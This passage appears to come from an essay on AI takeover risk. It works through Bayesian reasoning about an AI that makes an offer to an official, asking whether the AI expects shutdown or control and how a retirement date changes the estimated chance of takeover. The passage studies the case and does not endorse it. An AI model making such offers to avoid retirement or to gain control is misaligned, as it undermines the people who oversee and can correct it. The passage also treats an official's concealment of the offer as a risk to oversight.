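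The developer can also tell the institution whether it was about to retire the model. Suppose 80 percent of AIs that expect shutdown have a retirement date within the month, compared with 10 percent of those that expect control. If the institution has established that an AI acting alone made the offer, and thinks the two expectations are equally likely, learning of such a date should cut its estimate of a takeover from 47.5 percent to about 14 percent. An official who conceals the offer to protect himself cannot ask the developer for that date, so the institution has to make it safe for him to report the offer.
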